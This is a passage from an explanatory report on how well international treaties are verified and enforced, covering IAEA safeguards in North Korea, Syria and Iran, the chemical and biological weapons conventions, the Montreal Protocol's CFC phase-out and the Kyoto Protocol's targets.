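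International bodies detected North Korea's plutonium programme but failed to enforce the rules against it. Under a 1994 deal with the United States, North Korea froze its plutonium plants, with IAEA inspectors on site. The deal broke down in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of enriching uranium elsewhere. The inspectors could not check this because they were confined to the frozen plants. North Korea expelled them, withdrew from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions only after that test, and in 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored them.

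According to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, North Korea is the only state to have left the treaty, and no state has produced nuclear weapons while subject to it and its safeguards. That is a real achievement, but this wording makes the system look somewhat more successful than it was, because North Korea may have separated enough plutonium for one or two bombs after joining the treaty but before inspectors arrived.

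The IAEA failed to detect a reactor that Syria was building in its eastern desert, apparently with North Korean help. Israel stopped the project by bombing the building in 2007, acting outside the treaty system. The IAEA began to investigate only after the United States published its intelligence in 2008, by which time Syria had cleared the site. Syria allowed one visit, during which inspectors collected uranium particles, and then refused further access. In 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building had very likely been an undeclared reactor, and its Board voted 17 to 6 to report Syria to the Security Council, which took no action. In 2025, after a change of government, Syria agreed to open the suspected sites.

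### Iran

An exiled opposition group exposed Iran's secret programme in 2002. Inspectors then confirmed violations, and the Board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and imposed several rounds of sanctions when it did not. The pressure helped produce the 2015 nuclear deal, in which Iran accepted extensive inspection and limits on enrichment in exchange for sanctions relief. Iran also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol provisionally. The deal was a set of political commitments, not a treaty, though the Security Council endorsed it.

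Up to this point the system had worked, though slowly. Detection came late and from outside the inspectorate, but inspectors then built a detailed case and the major powers acted on it together. In 2018 the United States withdrew from the deal and reimposed its own sanctions. Wasil and colleagues, citing IAEA reports, note that Iran was complying at the time. Iran kept to the limits for a while, then abandoned them step by step and eventually enriched uranium to 60%. Inspectors could report this, but they could not restore the deal after the United States had left it.

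On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in non-compliance, mainly because Iran had never explained uranium traces at undeclared sites. The same day Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that morning. The United States later joined, and in twelve days the two countries destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know the new plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

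Iran's parliament voted on 25 June 2025 to suspend cooperation with the IAEA. Grossi replied that a domestic decision did not change Iran's obligations under the treaty (UN News, 2025). Inspectors later regained some access, returning to the Bushehr power plant in late August. In November, the IAEA (2025) reported inspections at many of the facilities that had not been bombed.

Even this limited access ended with the war that began on 28 February 2026. Grossi's June statement to the Board (IAEA, 2026) reported that all field inspections had stopped in February and that only one, at Bushehr, had taken place since. Inspectors entered no declared facility between that visit and the September Board meeting, according to *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (UK government, 2026), a joint statement with France, Germany and the United States. In November, *West presses Iran at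 IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported that Bushehr was again the only place inspected in the previous quarter. None of the visits since June 2025 has been to a bombed site. The IAEA aims to detect a diversion of highly enriched uranium within one month, but it has been unable to verify Iran's stock for about seventeen months.

Iran and the Western powers disagree about why inspectors have not returned. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, called safe access "materially impossible" because of the strikes and the continuing threat of more. President Masoud Pezeshkian has said that Iran will accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement. The Western governments, citing the IAEA, say that no technical or safety reason prevents inspectors from returning. The war can explain some of the missed visits, but it explains the missing paperwork less well. According to the joint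 September statement, Iran had sent no information about its declared material and facilities since June. Since Iran says it would accept verification as part of a deal, it is presumably also withholding inspections to gain leverage in negotiations.

The Board's own rules do not bind it very tightly in practice. Its statute requires it to report a finding of non-compliance to the Security Council, but the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), the speech that introduced the resolution to report Iran, recounts how the Board held off at successive meetings to give Iran more time. The Board reported Iran on 9 September 2026, fifteen months after the finding, by 23 votes to 3 (China, Russia and Niger), with eight abstentions.

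The referral is unlikely to lead to new sanctions. China and Russia let the Security Council act in 2006, but they could veto new sanctions now, and both joined Iran in a statement that the Board's decision had no legal basis. Six of the Council's older resolutions on Iran came back into force in September 2025, so Iran is already required to suspend enrichment, but inspectors cannot check whether it has.

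Enforcement has failed in Iran since 2018, and detection has failed since June 2025. Bombing that month destroyed enrichment capacity, which no IAEA Board resolution had done, but it also left inspectors unable to keep track of the uranium of greatest concern, which they had been measuring until then.

### Did the treaty reduce weapons programmes?

In 1963, President Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do. *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* observes that scholars have mostly judged the NPT by whether new nuclear states appear. But Kennedy's figure was a guess that proved wrong, so it is a poor estimate of what would have happened without the treaty.

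Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu counted thirteen statistical studies of the relationship between NPT membership and nuclear proliferation. Six found less proliferation among members, and the other seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. Most members probably never wanted a bomb, so even a clear difference might only reflect which states chose to join.

Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016), in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, tried to account for other differences between members and non-members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. For each country in each year, they estimated how likely it was to have ratified the treaty by then, given its other characteristics. They then paired members with non-members that were similar on these measures. In the matched sample, the estimated yearly probability of pursuing nuclear weapons was 1.14% for members and 6.65% for non-members.

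This is a large effect, and CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* calls the study the most credible statistical answer so far. It also explains why the answer may be wrong. Some governments joined the treaty because they had no interest in the bomb. Others wanted one but gave it up under pressure, and still others inherited the treaty from predecessors and found that leaving would attract too much attention. The treaty constrained only the last two groups, and they have every reason to pretend they never wanted the bomb. Matching can easily miss that hidden interest. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that unmeasured factors would have to be quite strong to reverse their result, but weaker ones could still mean the true effect is much smaller than the estimate.

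Secrecy also makes the outcome hard to measure. Researchers must decide when each weapons programme began and ended, often from fragmentary evidence, and only ten countries have ever built a bomb, so recoding a few cases can change the findings. The errors may be biased, because a member that wants a bomb has more to hide than a non-member, which breaks no NPT promise by pursuing one. If researchers have missed more programmes among members, the treaty looks more effective than it is. The comparison also relies heavily on the treaty's first decades, because there have been very few non-members since the 1990s, and the most prominent, India, Pakistan and Israel, all have nuclear weapons.

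The study is still evidence against the view that the treaty did nothing. It finds a clear effect in the direction the treaty's supporters would expect, which the 2022 synthesis of treaty research did not find for security treaties in general.

### Alliances, cost and pressure

Many states had reasons other than the NPT to forgo nuclear weapons. Countries under American protection had less need for them, and the United States could pressure these countries by threatening to withdraw that protection. In South Korea and Taiwan, NPT membership alone was not enough to rule out a weapons program, and the United States intervened. South Korea ratified the treaty in 1975 while it was trying to buy a French plant for separating plutonium, and dropped the purchase the next year under heavy American pressure. Taiwan was already a member when the United States made it shut down a research reactor in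 1988.

Bomb programmes are also expensive and difficult, and supplier countries' export restrictions added to the cost for everybody. Libya, another member, secretly bought centrifuges and a weapon design from a Pakistani smuggling network but never got an enrichment plant running. The IAEA had not detected the programme, which Libya gave up in 2003 after talks with the United States and Britain.

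Some scholars think that American pressure was the main reason nuclear weapons did not spread further. The political scientist Nicholas Miller has argued that the threat of American sanctions deterred states that depended on the United States from starting weapons programmes. On this view, sanctions appear to fail because they are imposed only on states determined or independent enough to ignore the threat. Here the selection problem would make enforcement look less effective than it is, which would explain why North Korea and Iran are such discouraging examples.

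These explanations are difficult to separate from the treaty. American officials often pressed governments to ratify the NPT and accept inspection, and inspectors' findings gave other governments a reason to apply pressure. Backovsky and Bryson credit the combination of American leadership and an international institution that others regarded as legitimate. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them as its security improved and apartheid was ending, then joined the treaty in 1991. Inspectors went through its old production records to check that all the highly enriched uranium was accounted for. The treaty probably didn't cause the decision to disarm, but without safeguards South Africa's neighbours would have had to take its word that it had disarmed.

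### The nuclear states' side of the bargain

The five recognised nuclear states promised in the NPT to negotiate on disarmament, but no body verifies whether they do. The IAEA inspects some of their civilian plants by agreement but has no authority over their arsenals. The world's stock of nuclear warheads fell from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000 in 2025. Nearly all of the reduction came from the United States and Russia, through their own decisions and treaties with each other as the Cold War ended, and it is hard to show that the NPT caused any of it.

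The last of those treaties, New START, limited each side's deployed long-range warheads and let each inspect the other. According to Wasil and colleagues, Russia halted inspections in 2022 and suspended its participation in 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine, though both sides said they would keep to the numerical limits. The treaty expired in February 2026. No such treaty has ever limited China, which has been expanding its arsenal.

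Because they were dissatisfied with this record, many non-nuclear states wrote their own treaty, the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. It is binding and has been in force since 2021, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined. Almost all of its members had already promised under the NPT not to acquire nuclear weapons, so their full compliance with the new ban on possessing them is no evidence that the treaty has changed anything.

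## Why does the chemical weapons ban have inspectors while the biological weapons ban has none?

The bans on chemical and biological weapons make no exceptions, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five states keep their nuclear weapons. Both bans are binding and nearly universal. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has 193 members, and the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has 190. The chemical treaty created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which employs about 500 people and sends inspectors around the world, while the biological treaty created no organisation. Comparing the two therefore looks like a natural test of what inspection achieves.

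### How chemical inspections work

A state that joins the Chemical Weapons Convention has 30 days to declare any chemical weapons it owns and any plants that made them. It must then destroy both while OPCW inspectors watch. Every year it also declares civilian factories that handle certain chemicals, because many weapons ingredients have ordinary uses. The convention sorts the chemicals of most concern into three lists, called schedules, and restricts trade in them with non-members.

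| | Typical chemicals | Trade with non-members |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Weapons with almost no peaceful use, such as sarin and mustard agent | Forbidden |
| Schedule 2 | Ingredients with some industrial use, such as thiodiglycol, found in inks | Forbidden since 2000 |
| Schedule 3 | Chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene, for plastics | Exports need a promise of peaceful use from the buyer's government |

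Inspectors usually give a civilian plant two to five days' notice. They compare its production records with its declaration, look over the reactors and pipework, and may take samples. Before the Covid pandemic, they made 241 of these visits a year. More than 4,000 plants were open to inspection, so an ordinary plant could go many years without an inspection.

The trade limits gave countries with large chemical industries a reason to join. While the US Senate debated ratification in 1997, the American industry's trade association warned that staying out could cost up to $600 million a year in exports. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction* lists only four states outside the convention, which are Egypt, North Korea, South Sudan and Israel, which has signed but never ratified.

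Any member of the convention that suspects another of cheating can demand a challenge inspection at any site in that state's territory, and Wasil and colleagues note that the accused state cannot refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council, made up of 41 elected members, can stop a request it considers abusive, but only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. The accused state may cover sensitive equipment and negotiate over which rooms inspectors enter, and it can take more than four days to let them in.

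No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested a challenge inspection. A request can expose the accuser's intelligence sources and invite a retaliatory request, and a search that finds nothing may help the accused. Suppose a government is 80% sure that a rival has a hidden weapons store, and inspectors would find a real store 40% of the time. If they find nothing, the government should still be about 71% sure (0.48 ÷ 0.68), but the rival can now claim that inspectors cleared it. Members have therefore preferred private consultations, or investigations that the state concerned agrees to. The first request will also seem more hostile the longer the procedure goes unused.

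### The declared stockpiles

On 7 July 2023, the OPCW (2023) confirmed the destruction of the last declared chemical weapons, which belonged to the United States. By then, its inspectors had verified the destruction of 72,304 tonnes, well over 90% of it from Russia and the United States.

Few achievements of any multilateral body are measured as well as the tonnage of chemical weapons destroyed, but the convention can't be credited with all of it. A 1985 US law had already ordered most of the American stockpile destroyed. In 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cut their stocks to 5,000 tonnes each, though that agreement never took effect. Both countries would probably have destroyed a great deal without the convention. The convention required them to destroy everything they declared and let other states check that they did, and foreign money helped Russia pay for it. Russia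 finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023, both after the final deadline of 2012.

### Syria

In August 2013 an attack with sarin, a nerve agent, killed about 1,400 people in Ghouta, near Damascus. The United States threatened air strikes, and Syria joined the convention within weeks under an American-Russian deal. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and 27 production facilities. Ships carried the chemicals abroad in 2014, during the civil war, and the OPCW eventually verified that all the declared chemicals and facilities had been destroyed.

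But the declaration was incomplete. By May 2026 inspectors had raised 26 issues with it and resolved only seven, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). President Bashar al-Assad's forces also kept using chemical weapons, including sarin at Khan Shaykhun in 2017 and chlorine at Douma in 2018. Chlorine is a common industrial chemical that becomes a weapon when used as one, so destroying stockpiles could not have prevented every attack.

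At first the OPCW could say whether a chemical attack had taken place but not who was responsible. In 2015 the Security Council created a joint UN-OPCW team to identify the attackers. The team blamed Syria for several attacks, and Russia vetoed its renewal in 2017. OPCW members voted 82 to 24 in 2018 to give the job to the OPCW. Russia objected but could not block the decision, because the OPCW can decide matters of substance by a two-thirds majority. Results have been slow. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) describes a January 2026 report on an attack in October 2016, in which a Syrian air force helicopter dropped a gas cylinder on Kafr Zeita and injured 35 people.

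Members were slow to punish Syria too. In July 2020 the Executive Council gave it 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and the facilities behind three attacks in 2017. Syria did neither, and in April 2021 the members suspended its rights to vote, to stand for the Council and to hold office in the OPCW, the first such sanction on a member, according to Newsday. Russia and China had vetoed UN sanctions on Syria in 2017. The harshest penalties came from outside the treaty system. The United States bombed Syrian targets in 2017 and again, with Britain and France, in 2018, but neither the strikes nor the suspension led Syria to make an honest declaration.

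Progress resumed after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. The OPCW now thinks that more than 100 undeclared sites may have been involved in the chemical programme, beyond the 26 that Assad's government declared. In May 2026 its inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. OPCW members restored Syria's rights in July, and in August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 bombs. A UN official told the Security Council that the OPCW had not verified the destruction of any Syrian chemical munitions since 2014 (United Nations, *The situation in the Middle East*, 2026).

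Even a willing government can lose track of weapons. The OPCW had asked Syria to safeguard 75 undeclared cylinders at a base near Aleppo, but when inspectors arrived in January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Officials said they had been scrapped. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, doubts that a completely accurate declaration will ever be possible.

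### Poisonings and the limits of the mandate

In March 2018 the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter fell seriously ill in Salisbury, England, from a Soviet-developed Novichok nerve agent. Both survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died that July after handling a discarded perfume bottle containing the poison. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, but Russia denies involvement. OPCW laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the poison, but the organisation had no mandate to name the culprit. In 2020 OPCW laboratories also found a Novichok-type agent in samples from the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny.

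More than twenty countries expelled Russian officials over the Salisbury poisoning. OPCW members added Novichok agents to Schedule 1 in 2019 and did not re-elect Russia to the Executive Council in 2023, but none requested a challenge inspection. If Britain is right that Russia was responsible, Russia kept or made nerve agents beyond the roughly 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons whose destruction the OPCW had verified.

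Navalny died in prison in 2024. In February 2026 five European governments announced that laboratory tests showed he had been poisoned with epibatidine, a toxin from a South American frog. The OPCW's director-general replied that any toxic chemical used to kill people counts as a chemical weapon, whether it comes from an animal or a laboratory, and that the biological weapons ban may cover it too.

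The OPCW can test samples from a conflict without being able to assign blame. Its tests of samples from Ukrainian battlefields confirmed the presence of CS, a tear gas that the convention bans as a method of warfare. But Syria is the only country where members have authorised it to set up its own system for identifying perpetrators. It cannot investigate on its own initiative in Sudan, where there are also allegations of chemical attacks.

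### A biological ban based on trust

Governments at first discussed chemical and biological weapons together. In 1968 Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons separately, because a ban on them seemed easier to reach. President Nixon renounced biological weapons for the United States the next year, partly because his advisers saw little military use for them. The Soviet Union refused to admit foreign inspectors, and the United States was willing to accept a treaty without them.

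The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, but it does not require members to declare their laboratories or admit inspectors. A member that suspects another of breaking the ban can consult with it or complain to the UN Security Council, where a permanent member can veto an investigation. The first formal complaint came in 2022, when Russia alleged that American-supported laboratories in Ukraine were working on biological weapons. Only China voted with Russia for an investigation.

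The Soviet Union, which had helped write the treaty, broke it with a weapons programme that came to employ tens of thousands of people. Part of the programme was Biopreparat, a network of ostensibly civilian institutes set up in the early 1970s. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on tainted meat. Western governments learned the programme's size only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to the programme in 1992.

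That discovery helped persuade members to negotiate a verification protocol, a separate binding agreement that would have added checks to the treaty. Talks began in 1995, and by 2001 the chairman had a draft of about 200 pages. It would have created an organisation like the OPCW, required members to declare their most relevant laboratories, and allowed both randomly chosen visits and investigations of suspected violations.

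The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. It argued that inspectors would be unlikely to catch a determined cheat but might expose companies' trade secrets and American research on defences against biological weapons. That September the *New York Times* revealed that some of this research was secret and came close to what the treaty forbids, which gave the government another reason to avoid inspections. Other states also objected, and some developing countries wanted fewer export controls in return for accepting inspections. The remaining governments chose not to go ahead without the United States.

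The biological weapons treaty has had a support unit since 2006, now with about four staff. The unit organises meetings and collects the yearly reports on laboratories and disease outbreaks that members have promised to exchange. Only about half of the members send one, and nobody verifies the contents.

In 2022 members set up a working group to strengthen the biological weapons treaty, whose seven topics include compliance and verification. The group works by consensus, so any member can block the result. In 2025 it moved from general debate to drafting, but procedural deadlock at the end of the year prevented it from adopting a final report, according to *Biological weapons and health security threats*, a summary by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI.

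By August 2026 delegates had provisionally agreed on 93.5% of the text, but this percentage is a poor guide to how close they are to a deal. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of reports by the observer Richard Guthrie, explains that the agreed parts bind nobody if the deal as a whole fails. Iran and Russia had raised objections in earlier sessions, and in August the United States questioned references to "legally-binding" verification. Delegates also disagree about export controls, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) calls deeply contested.

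The group's last session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026. Italian ambassador Leonardo Bencini warned in August that without agreement the process "risks imploding", according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). But even full agreement on the draft would not create an inspectorate. The draft would set up one mechanism to review new science and another to support peaceful uses of biology, while its section on verification covers what members might discuss next.

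### Why only one ban has inspectors

Timing explains much of the original difference between the two treaties. The Soviet Union refused foreign inspectors in 1972 but accepted them in 1987, and negotiators finished the chemical treaty in 1992, when relations between Moscow and Washington were unusually good. Timing is a much weaker explanation for the failure of the biological protocol, because most of those talks also took place in the 1990s.

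The military value of the weapons also mattered. Armies had used poison gas in battle and kept large stocks of it, so a government that gave up its own needed to know that its rivals had done the same. Biological weapons seemed slow and unpredictable, so banning them without inspections seemed a small risk. The Soviet programme showed that the two superpowers had judged that risk differently. But governments took biological weapons far more seriously by 2001 and still didn't agree on inspections, so low military value can't explain that failure.

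Cheating is harder to detect with biological weapons than with chemical ones. An army needs tonnes of nerve agent to fight with, and making it takes distinctive ingredients and leaves lasting traces. Bacteria that divide every half hour can multiply a millionfold in ten hours, so the material accounting that nuclear inspectors use would be almost meaningless. The same equipment can produce either a vaccine or a weapon, and defensive research often requires working with dangerous germs.

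Inspectors can sometimes detect banned biological work, though. In the 1990s, UN inspectors found that Iraq had imported tens of tonnes of growth medium for bacteria, far more than its hospitals needed. This evidence helped force Iraq to admit in 1995 that it had run a biological weapons programme. But those inspectors worked under Security Council orders after a war, with much wider access than the protocol would have given.

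Chemical companies helped negotiators design and test inspections in the 1980s, while American drug companies opposed random visits to their laboratories under the biological weapons ban. A chemical plant often makes a well-known product in bulk, but a biotechnology firm's most valuable secret may be a single strain of microbe that a visitor could carry away on a swab. The OPCW's *Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2025) describes its strict rules for protecting confidential information, and the draft protocol to the biological weapons ban contained similar protections. Secrecy alone therefore needn't have ruled out inspections, but it became a stronger objection because many officials doubted that visits would catch cheats, so companies would have been taking a risk for little benefit.

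Biological inspections were probably never added later mainly because violations are hard to detect, with commercial and military secrecy as a further reason. This is a judgement based on the history of two negotiations, and a somewhat different weighting of these reasons would also fit that history.

### Did inspectors make states comply?

Members of the chemical treaty destroyed their declared stockpiles while the Soviet Union cheated on the biological one, but this does not show that inspection worked, because the treaties differ in all the ways just described, any of which could also affect compliance. Syria also repeatedly used chemical weapons under the inspected ban, while no government is known to have used biological weapons on a comparable scale since 1975. This contrast is weak evidence against inspection, because chemical weapons are easier to use on a battlefield.

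Known violations are also a misleading measure, because inspectors help to reveal them. Suppose four members of an inspected treaty cheat, each with a 75% chance of exposure, while ten members of an uninspected treaty cheat, each with a 10% chance. On average, the world would learn of three cheats under the inspected treaty and one under the other, even though fewer members of the inspected treaty cheated. The United States has accused Russia and North Korea of currently running biological weapons programmes, but the biological weapons treaty provides no inspectors to check.

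Syria offers a better comparison, because the convention and the OPCW's legal powers stayed much the same when the government changed in December 2024, yet hidden weapons began to appear. Similarly, in Libya, Muammar Gaddafi's government declared a stock of mustard agent after joining the convention in 2004, and the authorities that replaced it in 2011 declared shells it had hidden. In both countries, inspectors could verify the destruction of what a government declared but could not make it declare everything. They still made a difference in Syria by keeping questions open, which stopped Assad's government from passing off its declaration as complete and gave its successor a list of problems to work through.

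## Why did the ozone treaty achieve more than the climate treaties?

The ozone treaty has no inspectors either, but its members have phased out about 99% of the ozone-destroying chemicals it covers. Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light, so thinner ozone leads to more skin cancer and eye disease. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, drift upwards and destroy this ozone.

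The climate treaties have a much weaker record, even though governments copied the ozone treaty's structure. Both efforts began with a framework convention, which states a shared aim, sets up research and regular meetings, and leaves the costly duties to later agreements. The 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer required no cuts in CFCs, which came two years later with the Montreal Protocol. The 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change led to the Kyoto Protocol in 1997 and the Paris Agreement in 2015.

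### How members tightened the ozone rules

The first version of the Montreal Protocol was modest. Rich countries had to freeze their consumption of CFCs at the 1986 level and halve it by the end of the 1990s. Under the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, the halving would go ahead unless a two-thirds majority of members voted otherwise.

The protocol also gave its members an unusual power to go further. An amendment that adds a new chemical binds only the states that accept it, as is usual for treaties, but members can change the timetable for a chemical already on the list through an "adjustment". If they try and fail to reach consensus, they can adopt the adjustment by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol* records that such a decision binds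 every party and normally takes effect six months after the UN circulates it. A government that voted against it must therefore comply or leave the protocol. Members have so far always reached consensus, perhaps partly because a government that holds out knows it could lose a vote.

The parties to the Montreal Protocol quickly used their power to tighten its limits. In June 1990 they agreed in London to end CFC consumption in rich countries by 2000, and the *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) were in force by March 1991. In 1992 they brought the deadline forward to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010.

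Expert panels gave member governments reasons to tighten the rules. At least every four years, separate panels review the state of the ozone layer, the effects of its loss, and the available substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals. The panel on substitutes includes engineers from companies that use these chemicals. The panel's members could tell governments which uses were easy to give up, and then take the replacement methods back to their own industries.

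### How the protocol brought in outsiders

A country outside the protocol could have profited by making cheap CFCs while its competitors paid for substitutes. The protocol therefore restricts trade with non-members. From 1990 members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members. Later they also had to stop exporting CFCs to them and importing products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. A non-member could avoid the restrictions by showing that it kept to the same limits. The pressure to join grew with membership, because each new member closed another market to non-members.

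Developing countries objected that they had done little to cause the problem and did not want to pay for solving it. The Montreal Protocol gave those that used little CFC per person ten extra years to meet each limit, and let producers in rich countries slightly exceed their own limits to supply them. China and India still stayed out, so in 1990 members created the Multilateral Fund. It pays the extra costs of switching to substitutes, such as new equipment for a refrigerator factory, but not for modernising the rest of the plant. Donor and recipient countries have seven seats each on its executive committee. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992, and by the early 2020s the Fund had approved roughly $4 billion in spending. It's hard to say how much of the later membership came from the money and how much from the trade restrictions, because the two began at almost the same time.

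When a member falls behind, a committee of ten states looks into the reasons and recommends a response. Many states have reported themselves. Members usually respond with a plan with deadlines and financial help, but they can also issue cautions or suspend a state's trading rights under the protocol. In 1995 Russia admitted that it would miss the 1996 deadline. The other members restricted its exports of the chemicals, over its objections, while donors offered to pay for closing its factories. Russia ended production in 2000. This response combined the help that Chayes and Chayes favoured with the penalty that Downs and colleagues thought necessary.

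### How much of the phase-out did the treaty cause?

Every country has joined the protocol. According to the UN's handbook on the ozone convention (2018), the ozone layer is healing and should recover by around mid-century. Recovery is slow because CFCs stay in the air for decades, and over Antarctica it may take until the 2060s.

To estimate what would have happened without the treaty, NASA scientists in 2009 simulated a world in which production of ozone-destroying chemicals kept growing by 3% a year, and found that two-thirds of the ozone layer would be gone by 2065. That is probably too pessimistic, since governments would have reacted to rising skin cancer long before then. The United States had banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978 without a treaty. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler pointed out in 1997 that many signatories had cut CFCs further and earlier than the original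 protocol required, which suggests that its first targets were undemanding.

Their objection is weaker for what came afterwards. Going from a 50% cut to a complete phase-out required much more from rich countries, and most developing countries probably would not have given up CFCs by 2010 without the Fund or the trade restrictions. Because every country now belongs to the ozone treaty, there is no comparison group and the size of its effect remains uncertain, but few experts doubt that it was large.

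Members have since used the protocol to address a climate problem. Many manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. Under the Kigali Amendment of 2016, in force since 2019, rich countries are to cut HFCs by 85% by 2036 and developing countries by 80 to 85% in the 2040s. Scientists estimate that this could avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. Because the protocol did not already control HFCs, adding them required an amendment, which binds only states that ratify it. More than 160 have done so, and from 2033 they must restrict trade in HFCs with states that have not.

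### The return of CFC-11

The protocol relies on governments to report their own production and trade. By 2010 every government was reporting that it had stopped making CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, and for several years the reports showed no further production.

Scientists can check the total independently, because sunlight in the upper atmosphere destroys CFC-11 at a known rate of about 2% a year:

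emissions = amount destroyed − fall in the amount in the air.

Suppose the air holds 5 million tonnes of a gas and sunlight destroys 100,000 tonnes a year. If the stock falls by only 45,000 tonnes that year, 55,000 tonnes must have entered the air. Some leakage is normal, since old refrigerators and foam release the gas for decades. But that leakage should shrink over time, so the fall in the stock shouldn't slow much.

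In 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that the decline in CFC-11 had slowed by about half after 2012. They calculated that yearly emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%, and concluded that somebody was probably making the gas again. Differences between the northern and southern hemispheres, and measurements in Hawaii, suggested that the source was in eastern Asia.

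Two kinds of evidence narrowed the search. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, contacted Chinese foam makers, and eighteen of them said they used CFC-11 because it was cheaper and worked better. Stations in South Korea and Japan had also recorded spikes in the gas when the wind blew from certain directions. By running weather models backwards, scientists traced the spikes to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei. In 2019 they estimated that this region accounted for 40 to 60% of the global increase. Nobody has located the source of the rest, because large parts of the world have no station close enough.

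China inspected foam factories, shut down illegal producers and prosecuted some of them. Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019 and returned to roughly their level before 2012. The illegal production had lasted long enough to delay the ozone layer's recovery slightly.

Detection took about five years and depended on research stations that happened to be downwind. But the scientists could measure air over Korea without China's permission, whereas inspectors in Iran have needed Iran's permission to count uranium. The Chinese government also had good reason to act once the evidence was public. The illegal factories belonged to small private firms, and China had spent two decades and hundreds of millions of dollars from the Fund closing the legal ones.

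### Kyoto's binding targets

In the Kyoto Protocol, 37 industrialised countries and the European Union agreed to cut greenhouse gas emissions to an average of 5.2% below 1990 levels over the years 2008 to 2012. Each of them had its own binding target, but developing countries, including China and India, had none. Countries with targets could also meet them by trading emission permits or paying for cuts elsewhere.

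The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol but never ratified it. Five months before the Kyoto conference, the Senate had voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that would seriously harm the American economy or that set no limits for developing countries. President Bush rejected the protocol in 2001. It could take effect only after 55 countries ratified it, including industrialised countries that accounted for at least 55% of that group's 1990 emissions. Without the United States, this gave Russia a near-veto. Russia ratified in late 2004, and the protocol took effect in February 2005. Russia's target was to stay at its 1990 level, which required no cuts because its emissions had already fallen by about a third when the Soviet economy collapsed.

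On paper, Kyoto had stronger enforcement than most environmental treaties. Its compliance committee had an enforcement branch, which could suspend a country's right to trade permits. The branch suspended several countries, including Greece and Ukraine, for keeping poor records of their emissions, and lifted the suspensions once the records improved. A country that exceeded its limit by 100 million tonnes would have to make up 130 million in the next period. But a government could avoid this penalty by refusing a target for the next period or by leaving the protocol, and members never adopted the amendment that would have made the penalty legally binding.

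Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6% below their 1990 level, but by 2010 they were about 17% above it. In December 2011 its government announced that it would withdraw from the Kyoto Protocol, saying it would otherwise have to spend about C$14 billion on permits. The withdrawal took effect a year later, just before the first period ended, and Canada faced no penalty. Japan, Russia and New Zealand stayed in but took no targets for the second period.

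That second period was to run from 2013 to 2020. The parties agreed on its targets in 2012, but the targets were in an amendment that three-quarters of the parties had to ratify. The amendment came into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period. The London adjustments on CFCs had come into force in about eight months.

### Did Kyoto reduce emissions?

All 36 countries that ratified the Kyoto Protocol, stayed in it and had targets for its first commitment period met those targets, nine of them by buying permits or credits. But much of the total cut in emissions came from the collapse of industry in the former Soviet bloc, so the compliance rate is weak evidence of the treaty's effect.

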